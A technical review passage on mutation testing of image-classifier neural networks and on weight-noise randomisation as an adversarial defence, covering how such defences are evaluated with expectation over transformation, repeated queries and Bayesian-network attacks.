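*TEASMA* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example with four MNIST images, which show a 3, a 5, another 3 and a 7. The original model labels all four correctly. One variant mislabels the first two images, which belong to two classes, and a second variant mislabels all four, which belong to three. The class-based score is (2 + 3)/(2 × 10) = 0.25. Under the simplest rule, the score is 1 because the test set detects both variants.

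A third formula averages the label change rate, which DeepMutation++ calls the killing score, over the test images. In the example, both variants change the label of the first two images and one variant changes the label of the other two, so the average is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5)/4 = 0.75. The same four images therefore score 0.25, 0.75 or 1 depending on the formula, which makes a published score hard to interpret if its formula isn't given.

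The 0.25 is low mainly because seven digits are missing from the test set, which limits its score to 0.3. On the full MNIST test set, with about 1,000 images per digit, the class-based score has the same weakness as the simplest rule. A variant that newly mislabels 0.3% of every digit would usually count as detected in nearly all ten classes. After the usual 90% accuracy filter, DeepMutation++ tries to prevent such inflated scores by removing variants that more than 20% of the test inputs detect.

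### Detecting a fault across retrained models

DeepCrime, a tool that Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella published in 2021, introduces faults into the training program or the training data, then retrains the network. Its 24 operators imitate real mistakes by developers, such as wrong labels, a poor learning rate or a missing activation function.

Variants made by retraining need a different definition of detection, because even two runs of the same correct program produce networks that disagree on some images. DeepCrime therefore trains the original and the damaged program about 20 times each and compares the two groups of accuracies. The test set detects the fault if the difference is statistically significant, with a p-value below one threshold, and its effect size is at or above another.

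The mutation score for an operator is the share of its detectable settings that the test set detects. DeepCrime counts a setting as detectable if the training set detects it, since the network's results on its own training data should be the most sensitive to damage. For example, an operator might add noise to part of the training data. If the training set detects the fault whenever the noise affects at least 30% of the data, and the test set detects it only at 50% or more, the score is (1 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.3), or about 0.71.

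Comparing accuracies can miss damage that the class-based count detects. If a copy corrects 50 of the original's errors and makes 50 new ones, its accuracy is unchanged, but the class-based count includes every class in which a new error occurs.

### Variants from the same setting can differ widely

DeepMutation++ treats each altered copy as a complete mutant. Kim and colleagues tested whether one copy is enough by applying each of its operators 20 times to the same network, with the default settings. They used networks for four tasks: recognising MNIST digits, identifying speakers from recordings, estimating the direction of a person's gaze from a picture of the eye, and steering a simulated car. The last two networks output angles, so an answer counted as correct if it was close enough (within 5 degrees for gaze). The table gives the share of training inputs on which some of the 20 copies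 were right and others wrong:

| Operator | MNIST | Speakers | Eye gaze | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.28% | 8.63% | 70.52% | 33.24% |
| Shuffling weights | 67.11% | 81.21% | 98.04% | 74.62% |
| Blocking neurons | 33.07% | 70.17% | 91.90% | 30.74% |
| Inverting neurons | 99.97% | 100.00% | 98.30% | 46.27% |
| Swapping neurons | 79.33% | 45.27% | 94.91% | 42.12% |

Gaussian noise had little effect on the MNIST network, but with the same default settings, the gaze network's answers depended heavily on which random noise was drawn. Kim and colleagues suggest that the gaze and steering networks have less redundancy, so each weight matters more. The error tolerance may also contribute, because a small shift can turn a gaze estimate that is 4.9 degrees off from a correct answer into a wrong one.

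They then altered 20 separately trained originals once each. For MNIST with Gaussian noise, the figure rose from 0.28% to 1.11%. Most of that came from differences between the originals, because an operator that only removed dropout layers, which have no effect after training, gave 0.99%.

To find out how many copies a reliable estimate needs, Kim and colleagues calculated the relative standard error of the copies' average performance. With $N$ copies whose results have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, it is

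$$\frac{s}{\mu\sqrt{N}}$$

They called a setting stable once this fell below 5%, and added 20 copies at a time up to a limit of 100. Most settings for the gaze and steering networks were still unstable at 100 copies, which by the formula means the standard deviation was at least half the mean. A mutation score based on one copy per setting would be close to meaningless for such a network, and even for steadier networks a tester should repeat the calculation with new seeds and report the spread.

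### Searching for damage that is hard to detect

Kim and colleagues' own tool, MuFF, makes gentler changes. Its *weight inhibitor* picks a random share of the weights and shrinks each one by the same factor:

$$w' = w(1 - \lambda), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1$$

The *neuron inhibitor* picks neurons instead and shrinks only their outgoing weights. Unlike the multiplicative Gaussian noise in DeepMutation++, neither operator can enlarge a weight or reverse its sign. Only the choice of weights is random, which probably helps keep the copies alike.

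A binary search then sets $\lambda$. The tool starts in the middle of the range and alters each of 20 trained originals, making more copies if the results are unstable. If the results are still unstable at 100 copies, it tries a smaller $\lambda$. If they are stable and the training set detects the damage, it saves the mutant and tries a smaller $\lambda$ to find a mutant that is harder to detect. If the training set doesn't detect the damage, it tries a larger $\lambda$. The search ends when the remaining range is narrower than 0.0005, which takes about 11 rounds and between 220 and 1,100 altered copies.

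The purpose of the search is to produce mutants that good test sets detect and poor ones miss. Kim and colleagues measured this as *sensitivity*. They compared each full test set with a weakened version, from which they had removed the inputs that the network was least sure about:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{score of full set} - \text{score of weakened set}}{\text{score of full set}}$$

If the full set scores 0.8 and the weakened one 0.2, the sensitivity is 0.75. The results were:

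| Method | MNIST | Speakers | Eye gaze | Steering | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMutation++, all operators | 19.9% | 6.8% | 0.9% | 40.0% | 16.9% |
| DeepMutation++, Gaussian noise only | 96.8% | 25.9% | 1.3% | 40.1% | 41.0% |
| DeepCrime | 84.6% | 46.9% | 26.3% | 50.0% | 52.0% |
| MuFF, both inhibitors | 100.0% | 91.5% | 28.9% | 88.8% | 77.3% |

MuFF's average is 60 percentage points higher than DeepMutation++'s and 25 higher than DeepCrime's. DeepMutation++ also used the binary search in this comparison, so the search alone does not explain MuFF's lead. But much of the 60 points comes from drastic operators such as inversion and shuffling, whose damage even the weakened test set detects. MuFF's lead over Gaussian noise alone is 36 points, and only 3 on MNIST.

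Some of the 100% sensitivity values also need careful interpretation. Kim and colleagues record a sensitivity of 100% when the search finds usable mutants with the full test set but none with the weakened one. In preliminary runs on the gaze and steering networks, this sometimes happened because no candidate was stable, which is not evidence that the weakened set is poor.

The weakened sets also suit small weight changes particularly well, because Kim and colleagues removed low-confidence inputs from the classification sets. These inputs mostly have small margins, so their labels change most easily. High sensitivity therefore shows that the score falls when a test set loses its borderline inputs. The experiment doesn't show whether the score would reveal other gaps, such as a lack of photographs taken at night.

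### Do random variants resemble real faults?

Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, collected 86 real, reproducible faults in training programs and data, together with their corrected versions. They trained each version five times. For every test input $t$, they calculated the share of runs, $K(t)$, in which the corrected model was right and the faulty one wrong, and then did the same for mutants of the corrected model. The overlap between a mutant and a fault is

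$$\frac{\sum_t \min\left(K_{\text{mutant}}(t),\, K_{\text{fault}}(t)\right)}{\sum_t \max\left(K_{\text{mutant}}(t),\, K_{\text{fault}}(t)\right)}$$

The overlap is 1 if the same inputs reveal the mutant and the fault equally often, and 0 if no input reveals both. For example, if three inputs reveal the mutant with probabilities 0.2, 0.8 and 0, and the fault with probabilities 0.6, 0.8 and 0.4, the overlap is 1.0/1.8, or 0.56.

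DeepCrime's retrained mutants had the highest median overlap for 64 of the 86 faults, and their advantage over DeepMutation++ was statistically significant. But neither tool came close to reproducing real faults. Median overlap ranged from about 0.15 to 0.25 across DeepCrime's operators and stayed below 0.20 for every DeepMutation++ operator.

In *TensorMutation* (November 2026), Ahmed and colleagues tried to get realistic mutants without retraining each one. They used DeepCrime to make 25,252 pairs of original and retrained models from 71 small classifiers, and trained a second network on most of these pairs to predict how a given mistake changes the weights. They then compared four kinds of mutant with real faults in 12 classifiers:

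| Mutants | Median overlap with the real fault |
|---|---|
| Learned weight changes | 0.181 |
| DeepCrime | 0.130 |
| Random changes of the same size as the learned ones | 0.117 |
| DeepMutation++ | 0.058 |

After correction for multiple tests, the learned changes differed significantly from DeepMutation++ (p = 0.018), but not from the random changes (p = 0.168) or DeepCrime (p = 0.322). Ahmed and colleagues did not test the random changes against DeepMutation++. Every method scored zero for two of the 12 classifiers because their test sets were nearly useless. One test set had seven inputs, and the other had 200 inputs, of which only two were distinct.

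The random changes are the most informative comparison for anyone who uses plain noise. For each learned change, Ahmed and colleagues drew random ones with the same overall size, matching weights and biases separately, so that only the direction differed. Without this control, a method could appear realistic just because it causes about as much damage as real faults. If a fault causes 500 new errors and a mutant causes 50, their overlap cannot exceed 0.1, whichever inputs are involved. In one of the 12 cases, DeepCrime's mutants were so mild that their overlap could not exceed 0.008, which is what they scored. On that fault, the random changes scored 0.117 and the learned ones scored 0.248.

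Across the 12 cases, the median for the random changes is about halfway between those for DeepMutation++ and the learned changes. This suggests a good part of the improvement came from the size of the change. The learned direction probably helps too, since it did better than the random one in nine of the ten cases that were not ties. A tester with only a noise generator could get the improvement that comes from size by choosing a noise scale that causes about as many new errors as known faults do, but the usual accuracy filter may then reject most of the variants.

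Variants may be useful for comparing test sets even if they don't resemble faults. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues grouped the images that a network mislabels by their visual features and treated each group as one fault. They drew many subsets of the training data and fitted a curve that predicts, from a subset's mutation score, the share of faults it contains. They evaluated this using variants made without retraining, on seven networks and six image collections. The predictions for test subsets were off by 9 percentage points on average, compared with 17 and 18 points for two other measures of test quality.

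This is good evidence that the score is informative, with two reservations. First, the curve was strongly non-linear for most networks and varied widely between them, so a raw score of 0.8 does not mean the test set finds 80% of the faults. Second, larger subsets detect more variants and contain more kinds of error, so size alone could produce much of the relationship. Comparing subsets of equal size would be a stricter test.

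### What mutation testing costs

The LeNet-5 times of 49 minutes and 123 hours come from Abbasishahkoo and colleagues, who ran DeepMutation++ and DeepCrime on the same MNIST images. Kim and colleagues found that producing one mutant took an average of 23 seconds with DeepMutation++, 339 seconds with MuFF and 20,545 seconds (nearly six hours) with DeepCrime.

Even without retraining, the tester must run every variant on every test input. Ahmed and Makedonski (2026), in *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning*, cite an experiment in which running nearly 5,000 mutants on 10,000 test inputs took roughly three weeks on a powerful server. They reduce the number of retrained mutants by keeping only mutation operator settings whose mutants are hard to detect and behave like real faults. On faults they had not used to choose the settings, this removed up to 55.6% of the mutants while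 preserving typical levels of both qualities.

Other methods save time by testing only some of the mutants. Lyons and Ghanbari (2025), in *On Accelerating Deep Neural Network Mutation Analysis by Neuron and Mutant Clustering*, group mutants with similar changes in nearby places and test one from each group. This saved 35% of the time and changed the mutation score by 2% on average. Altering whole groups of similar neurons at once saved 70% of the time but changed the score by 27%, which is too much for most purposes.

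*Using Fourier Analysis and Mutant Clustering to Accelerate DNN Mutation Testing* (Ghanbari and Tavakkol, 2025) presents DM#, a method that groups mutants by behaviour. DM# runs each mutant on a small sample of the test set, often 0.1%, and uses a Fourier transform to turn its sequence of outputs into a list of frequencies and their strengths. It groups mutants with similar lists, then runs one mutant from each group on the full test set. In their experiments, this saved 28% of the time, with an average error of 0.7% in the mutation score.

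Mure, the method in *Provably Lossless Acceleration of DNN Mutation Testing via Memoization*, does not change the score. If a mutant differs from the original only from the tenth layer onwards, the first nine layers produce the same outputs in both, so Mure computes those outputs once and reuses them for every such mutant. It saved 45% on average, ranging from under 20% on two text classifiers to 76% on a ResNet-10 for CIFAR-10. In the same tests, DM# saved 64% with an average score error of 3.3%. A third method, which uses only test inputs near the decision boundary, saved 89% with an error of 5.0%, but its largest error was 19%.

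Mure saves less time as the share of altered neurons grows from 1% to 5%, because more variants then have a change in an early layer. Adding equal or proportional noise to every weight changes the first layer of every variant, so Mure has nothing to reuse. Of these approaches, only running fewer variants or fewer inputs then saves time.

### What a high score says about adversarial robustness

A high mutation score is weak evidence that a network resists attack. A test set scores high when it contains images that the original network labels correctly and its noisy variants mislabel, and these images can all be unaltered. In the linear example, adding 100 inputs that were zero on clean data made the classifier about eleven times easier to attack, but its variants behaved the same on that data, so the mutation score of a clean test set would not have changed.

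Adding adversarial examples to the test set helps less than one might expect, and the effect depends on the formula. Under the class-based rule, an image counts only if the original model labels it correctly, so an adversarial example that the original mislabels cannot detect any variant, even if variants give it a different label. Altered images that the original still labels correctly can count, and they may raise the score if the attack left them close to the decision boundary.

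Successful adversarial examples raise the score under the formula that averages label change rates. On MNIST, Wang and colleagues redrew 5% of the parameters and measured label change rates of 2.49% for normal images and 55.02% for FGSM examples. At those rates, replacing a tenth of the normal images with FGSM examples would raise the average from 2.5% to 7.7%. The test set improves because it now covers attacks, but the network has failed on every added image. Its accuracy on those images is what matters for robustness, and the tester can measure that without variants.

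*MUTEN* notes that the DeepMutation++ tool's designers suggested using the killing score to judge how robust a network is on a given input. The killing score is the label change rate, so it measures stability under changes to the weights, whereas an attacker changes the input.

The closest published measurements are of coverage, which is how thoroughly tests exercise a network. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found only a weak connection between coverage and how robust the network is. Mutation scores might track robustness better, since they at least depend on margins. To test this, one could train a few dozen networks on the same data, some of them adversarially, score one fixed test set on each with the same recipe and number of variants, and compare the scores with the networks' accuracy under a strong attack. The method of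 Abbasishahkoo and colleagues can't answer this question, because it assumes that test inputs follow the same distribution as the training data, and adversarial inputs do not.

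## Deploying perturbed variants as a defence, and testing that defence

An attacker with access to a network fits each adversarial example to that network's weights, so the example may fail on a system with slightly different weights. A defender can exploit this by answering each query with a freshly perturbed variant of the trained network, or with the majority label of several variants. This requires no retraining. The first experiments reported large gains, but they used adversarial examples made for the unperturbed network. Later attacks that accounted for the randomness removed most of the apparent benefit of similar defences.

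### Early experiments

In *Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness*, Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi (2018) added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the weights of small networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. The noise reduced accuracy on ordinary images by at most 0.7 percentage points. They then ran the C&W attack on the original networks and tested noisy copies on the resulting adversarial examples. The original MNIST network mislabelled every example, while a noisy copy labelled 74.2% of them correctly.

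That figure is for an attack that accepts any wrong label and stops as soon as it gets one. The copies did much worse as the attack demanded a larger margin $\kappa$ for the wrong label:

| Attack on the original network | κ = 0 | κ = 5 | κ = 10 | κ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, any wrong label | 74.2% | 58.1% | 45.6% | 27.9% |
| MNIST, chosen wrong label | 66.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, any wrong label | 68.6% | 63.9% | 48.1% | 27.4% |
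| CIFAR-10, chosen wrong label | 69.7% | 8.9% | 0.2% | 7.1% |
| Traffic signs, chosen wrong label | 41.4% | 1.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

For MNIST attacks aiming for a chosen label, raising $\kappa$ from 0 to 5 eliminated the benefit and increased the average L2 change to the image by only 20%. The slower decline for MNIST attacks aiming for any wrong label may be misleading. Their average L2 change was about the same at $\kappa = 20$ as at $\kappa = 0$, so they may not have reached the requested margins.

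At $\kappa = 0$, the variants did better than the first-order formula allows, since it predicts that at most half of them will change any given label. Perhaps these examples lie in thin regions that the original network mislabels, where most shifts of the boundary restore the right label.

The voting results are puzzling. When attacks aimed for a chosen label on MNIST at $\kappa = 5$, single copies were right on 0.0% of the examples, yet a vote among 50 copies was right on 58.0%. A vote can hardly be right when almost every voter is wrong, so the copies in the vote must have differed from the single ones. Perhaps each new copy started from the previous one, so the noise built up. That would also explain why accuracy fell from 65.1% with ten voters to 33.5% with 50 when attacks aimed for any wrong label on CIFAR-10 at $\kappa = 0$.

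Zhou and colleagues also answered queries with a network picked at random from ten separately trained ones, of which the attacker knew only one. Against attacks aimed at a chosen label on MNIST at $\kappa = 5$, this system was right 92.4% of the time. Separately trained networks share fewer weaknesses than noisy copies do, but the result also depends on the other networks staying secret. Their PGD tests are weaker evidence, because the undefended CIFAR-10 network still labelled 43.5% of the images correctly at a perturbation limit of 0.03, where a well-tuned attack leaves almost none correct.

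Potdevin and colleagues ran a much larger test, using VGG19 and 35,104 ImageNet photographs. They guessed that attacks exploit a few very sensitive combinations of neurons, and that a small change to the weights would disrupt those combinations. They compared four defences: noise on the input, equal noise on the weights, both together, and RPENN, which uses proportional noise and takes a vote among up to 127 variants. The six attacks were FGSM, BIM, DeepFool, JSMA, C&W and L-BFGS, an early attack that uses a general-purpose optimiser to search for a small change to the image.

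Plain input noise did best overall, which surprised the researchers. Only large RPENN votes came close to it in accuracy, and they took far more computation. Every defence also reduced accuracy on the unaltered photographs, all of which VGG19 labels correctly. With the noise that worked best against the attacks, accuracy on these photographs fell to about 94% for input noise, 91% for equal weight noise, 93% for single RPENN variants and 96% for votes. L-BFGS was the hardest attack to resist and BIM the easiest.

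Potdevin and colleagues also imagined a company shipping the network to many phones, each with its own seed, and measured how many adversarial images would fool at least a given share of 128 such installations. The number of images that fooled all of them fell quickly as the number of installations grew. Probability explains some of this drop, since an image that fools 90% of variants has only about a one-in-700,000 chance of fooling all 128. Some of the curves still did not approach zero, and the researchers expect that certain adversarial images are nearly immune to the noise.

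The assumed attacker could read the weights and lacked only the random seeds, but all six attacks targeted the unperturbed VGG19. The experiment therefore measured how well ordinary adversarial examples transfer to noisy copies, not how well the defence withstands an attack aimed at it.

### Averaging over the noise

The standard way to attack a randomised system is *expectation over transformation* (EOT). The attacker can't know which variant will answer, so they look for an input that does badly on average over the noise. If $f(w+\nu, x)$ is the probability that a variant with noise $\nu$ gives the correct label, the attacker lowers its average using

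$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_\nu\left[f(w+\nu, x)\right] = \mathbb{E}_\nu\left[\nabla_x f(w+\nu, x)\right] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x f(w+\nu_i, x)$$

At each step of PGD, the attacker draws $k$ new sets of noise, computes a gradient for each, and follows the average. MUTEN averages gradients similarly, but it attacks the original network instead of a randomised one.

The linear classifier with 100 weights of 0.1 shows why this works. The gradient of a variant's score is $w + \nu$, and because the noise has mean zero, the average gradient is $w$, the gradient of the original. An attacker who lowers every input coordinate by 0.4 brings the original score from 2 to −2. The changed input fools 97.7% of variants, so a vote among many of them will almost always be wrong.

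Suppose the attacker uses only one draw of the noise. With $\sigma = 0.1$, about 16% of the weights in that draw have the wrong sign, so the attacker moves about 16 coordinates in the wrong direction. The original score then falls only to about −0.7, and the input fools about 75% of fresh variants. Averaging ten draws gets 99.9% of the signs right. An evaluator who uses too few draws to save computing time can therefore overestimate the defence.

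Athalye and colleagues used expectation over transformation (EOT) to attack two randomised defences from ICLR 2018, neither of which changes the weights. One of them, stochastic activation pruning, switches off neurons at random but is more likely to keep the most active ones. Its designers had tested it with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues summed gradients over ten random draws and fixed a numerical fault that made the gradients explode. Their attack reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 0% at a perturbation limit of 0.031.

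The other defence randomly resizes each image and pads its edges. Its designers tested it with an attack on a small fixed set of resizing patterns, which left 32.8% accuracy on ImageNet. They considered an attack on many more patterns computationally impossible. According to Athalye and colleagues, the fixed-set attack had overfitted to its patterns. An attack that averaged over the whole distribution of patterns reduced accuracy to 0.0%.

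### Repeated queries and what counts as success

A randomised system can give different answers to the same input, so measuring its robustness requires defining a successful attack. Athalye and colleagues also used a strict definition, counting an attack as successful only if the system was wrong ten times out of ten. Accuracy by that definition was still 0.0% for random resizing and below 10% for activation pruning.

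Other attackers need only one wrong answer. Someone trying to get a banned image past a filter can keep submitting it. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, point out that if a system answers correctly with probability $p$ each time, the chance that it answers correctly $N$ times in a row is

$$p^N$$

A system with fixed noise gives the same answer each time a query is repeated, so repeating it gives no new information. On a single query, the system has the same accuracy on average as one that draws new noise for each query.

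Here is the linear example again, with each query going to a fresh variant:

| Change to each coordinate | Wrong on one query | Wrong at least once in 10 | Wrong all 10 times | Vote of 101 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2.3% | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.21 | 54% | over 99.9% | 0.2% | 79% |
| −0.3 | 84.5% | nearly 100% | 19% | nearly 100% |
| −0.4 | 97.7% | 100% | 79% | 100% |

For the change of −0.21, the reported attack success rate for the same defence could be 0.2% or 99.9%. Even with the clean input, the chance of at least one wrong answer in 100 queries is 90%. A vote fixes that, but it makes the system wrong more often once an attack has pushed the original score below zero. Computing the seed from the input would not help much, because an attacker can change one pixel slightly to get a new draw.

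Lucas and colleagues tested this with randomised smoothing. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and grouped the results into votes of different sizes. Against an attacker who repeats queries, the random version did worse than a version with fixed noise at every vote size, including the usual size of 100.

They also attacked three defences with and without fresh noise. Two of them, randomised smoothing and a method based on an energy function, were about equally robust either way. The third, DiffPure, adds noise to each image and then cleans it up with a generative model. Its accuracy under attack was 67% with fixed noise, 83% with two alternating patterns, and 88% with fully random noise. Three patterns worked as well as full randomness. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the robustness comes from the cleaning. The jump from 67% to 88% looks suspicious,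 since an attacker should be able to average over three known patterns. The attack was probably poorly suited to changing noise.

All three defences put the noise on the input, but the argument about repeated queries applies equally to weight noise.

### Networks with sampled weights

Of the well-tested methods, Bayesian neural networks are the most similar to weight-noise defences. They learn a distribution over weights, sample several networks from it, and average the predictions. In the simplest kind, each weight has its own learned mean and standard deviation, so sampling a network is equivalent to adding Gaussian noise with a trained scale to the mean weights.

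Several papers reported that such networks resist attack without special training. Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks Against Different Types of Attacks*, generated adversarial examples by attacking an ordinary network, so they tested whether those attacks transfer to Bayesian networks. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022) attacked the Bayesian networks themselves and reported high accuracy. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, examined the code behind this claim and others, corrected its errors, and repeated the attacks. On MNIST, accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack fell from the reported 97.0% to 2.19% for one type of Bayesian network, and from 93.8% to 0.07% for another.

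One error was to apply softmax twice. The networks already output probabilities, and the attack's loss function converted them again as if they were scores. With ten classes, this limits the loss to between about 1.5 and 2.5, however confident the network is. Very large scores also caused numerical overflow, which set the gradient to zero for many images.

Another error concerned the average. The attack averaged the gradients of the separate networks' losses, whereas Feng and colleagues recommend averaging the predictions first and attacking the loss of the result:

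$$L\left(\mathbb{E}_w[p(w, x)],\, y\right) \quad \text{instead of} \quad \mathbb{E}_w\left[L(p(w, x),\, y)\right]$$

Suppose a system averages the probabilities from three sampled networks to choose between two classes. If the networks' probabilities for the correct class are 0.95, 0.95 and 0.0001, the average loss is 3.1, which looks like a successful attack, but the average probability is 0.63 and the system answers correctly. If all three probabilities are 0.3, the average loss is only 1.2, yet the system is wrong. An attack that maximises the average loss can therefore keep raising the loss of one network it has already fooled without changing the system's answer.

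Feng and colleagues then trained their own Bayesian networks with four methods. At each step, their attack averaged over ten sampled networks, and they measured accuracy with 100. These are the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8/255 per pixel:

| Network | No attack | FGSM | PGD, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.5% | 24.0% | 4.7% |
| Dropout left on when answering | 94.1% | 26.5% | 4.2% |
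| Learned noise on each weight | 94.8% | 37.2% | 5.3% |
| Distribution fitted through the network's outputs | 93.5% | 43.9% | 5.2% |

Learned weight noise helped a good deal against FGSM but gave no advantage against PGD, so an evaluator who tried only FGSM would overestimate the defence. Flagging inputs on which the Bayesian networks were uncertain did not help either. Under PGD attacks that aimed only to change the label, the networks were often more certain about adversarial images than about clean ones.

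This is the strongest available evidence on weight noise as a defence, because the noise is on the weights and the attack averages over it. It doesn't cover RPENN, but RPENN's noise is untrained and centred on a single ordinary network, so there is little reason to expect RPENN to do better.

### Checking for masked gradients

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an attack is failing because of useless gradients:

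- a one-step attack does better than an iterative one
- a black-box attack does better than a white-box one
- an attack with no limit on the change still fails on some images
- random search finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed
- raising the limit does not raise the success rate

Each of these signs contradicts something that should hold for a working attack. An iterative attack, for instance, should do at least as well as a one-step attack because it has all the same options. Popovic and colleagues' counterexample showed that the absence of these signs doesn't prove the gradients are sound.

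Feng and colleagues advise testers of randomised networks to freeze the normalisation layers, leave the random parts switched on, and check that the gradients never vanish during the attack. If the system survives even when the attack can make large changes to the input, the next step is to fix a few draws of the noise and attack the resulting ordinary networks. For a weight-noise defence, that means attacking individual variants with known seeds. If those attacks also fail, something other than the noise is stopping them.

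Athalye and colleagues argue that slowing an attacker down does not make a defence more robust. If an attack takes ten seconds on one defence and one second on another but succeeds equally often, they consider the defences equally robust. This is a sensible rule for evaluation, though the extra time may matter to someone who has to defend against thousands of attacks.

### Noise that is part of training

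Noise might work better as a defence if the network is trained with it than if it is added only at deployment. In *Adversarial Robustness through Random Weight Sampling*, Ma, Dong and Xu (2023) multiplied the input of one layer by random numbers whose means and standard deviations the network learned. Despite the title, this mainly perturbs the signals passing through the network. When they applied the random numbers to the layer's filters, which are its weights, accuracy under attack was 55.3% instead of 69.3%, and accuracy on clean images was 68.1% instead of 83.7%.

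They train adversarially, making each adversarial image with one draw of the noise and training on it with another. They also set a minimum for the total noise, because without one the network learns to reduce most of it to nearly zero. The results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 look impressive:

| Attack | Ordinary adversarial training | With trained noise |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 56.7% | 66.5% |
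| PGD, 20 steps | 52.2% | 69.5% |
| AutoAttack | 47.7% | 73.6% |
| DeepFool | 0.4% | 82.5% |

However, the order of the attacks suggests that the noise may be masking gradients. Against the ordinary network, AutoAttack, a suite of strong attacks, does best of the first three, followed by PGD and then FGSM. The order is reversed against the noisy network, where the one-step attack, FGSM, does best, which is the first of the five signs of masked gradients.

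The published test procedure explains how this can happen. It draws the noise once, runs the whole PGD attack against that draw without averaging over others, and measures accuracy on a new one. The minimum noise level is also meant to make gradients from different draws point in different directions, which defeats an attack based on a single draw. The DeepFool result fits this too, since a new draw can easily restore the right label of an image just past the decision boundary.

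Some of the robustness is surely real, because the network trained on adversarial images. An attack that averages over the noise would show how much of the improvement over ordinary adversarial training remains.

In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) base their method on the brain, where responses to the same stimulus vary in a correlated way. They add noise to the activations of one layer, usually the second, rather than to the weights. They run clean and attacked versions of the training images through the network, record how the layer's activations change, and draw noise with the same covariance as those changes. The noise is therefore largest in the directions in which attacks push the activations. They then retrain the later layers on clean images with the noise switched on, so that those layers learn to ignore these directions.

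One test used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. At a limit of 0.16, a network with this structured noise had an accuracy of 0.33, compared with 0.04 for plain noise of the same total strength and 0.00 for no noise. The text gives higher accuracies, 0.55 for structured noise and 0.24 for plain noise, at a nearly identical limit of 0.166. Both sets of figures favour structured noise, but the exact size of the benefit is uncertain.

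Preble and colleagues do not mention averaging over the noise in their attacks, so these accuracies are probably too high as well. But their results lack the warning signs in the previous table. PGD is stronger than the one-step attack, leaving an accuracy of 0.35 rather than 0.50, and a black-box attack is the weakest, leaving 0.75. Comparing structured noise with plain noise is also fairer than comparing noise with no noise, since the lack of averaging weakens the attack in both cases. Retraining may have made the later layers more robust even with the noise switched off, which would be easy to test.

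Ordinary adversarial training still did better, with a best accuracy of 0.74 under PGD at a limit of 0.1, compared with 0.57 for structured noise. Preble and colleagues present their method as a proof of concept, and their results don't directly support adding plain noise to the weights of a trained network.

### When a random classifier can beat a fixed one

If the attacker's inputs are fixed in advance, randomness can't help. The accuracy of a random choice among classifiers is the average of their accuracies, so the best one alone does at least as well. Any advantage has to come from the attacker having to choose an input before the system draws its noise. Write $c(f, x')$ as 1 if classifier $f$ labels the altered input $x'$ correctly and 0 if not. Then, for one image,

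$$\min_{x'}\, \mathbb{E}_f\left[c(f, x')\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_f\left[\min_{x'} c(f, x')\right]$$

The left side is the accuracy of the random system when the attacker must use one input against every variant. The right side is the average accuracy when the attacker can tailor an input to each variant. So a random classifier is at least as robust as its average member, though not necessarily as robust as its best one. If a single change to the input fools all the variants, the two sides are equal and randomness adds no robustness.

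If an attacker can fool any one of three classifiers but never two at once, each classifier used alone fails every time. Choosing one at random fails a third of the time, while a majority vote, which needs no randomness, never fails. If the attacker can fool any two but not all three, the vote always fails and the random choice fails two thirds of the time. With two classes, a random choice therefore beats a vote only if the attacker can fool more than half the variants but not all of them. That advantage shrinks each time the attacker repeats a query.

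In the linear example, whether noise helps depends on how much the attacker can change each coordinate. With changes of up to 0.3, the original classifier is always wrong and a random variant is right 15.5% of the time. With changes of up to 0.15, the original is always right, but a random variant is wrong about 30% of the time. Noise corrects the classification of some inputs that the attacker can push across the original boundary, but it also causes errors on some that the attacker can't. A network that already resists most attacks has more correct classifications that noise could turn into errors.

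The theory in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* covers a more favourable case. With unlimited data, networks sampled from the right distribution can be vulnerable in different directions, so that their gradients average to zero. Feng and colleagues accept the mathematics but do not think it explains the experiments. Noisy copies of one network are far from this case, because to first order their average gradient equals the original network's.

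The inequality also gives a way to measure how much the randomness contributes. The tester attacks 20 variants one at a time, knowing each seed, and averages their accuracies. The tester then attacks the random system as a whole, averaging over fresh noise at every step. In the linear example with changes of up to 0.3, the two accuracies are about 6% and 15.5%, so hiding the seed from the attacker adds about nine percentage points. If the second attack is too weak, the measured gap will be too large, so it helps to give that attack more steps and more noise draws until the accuracy stops falling.
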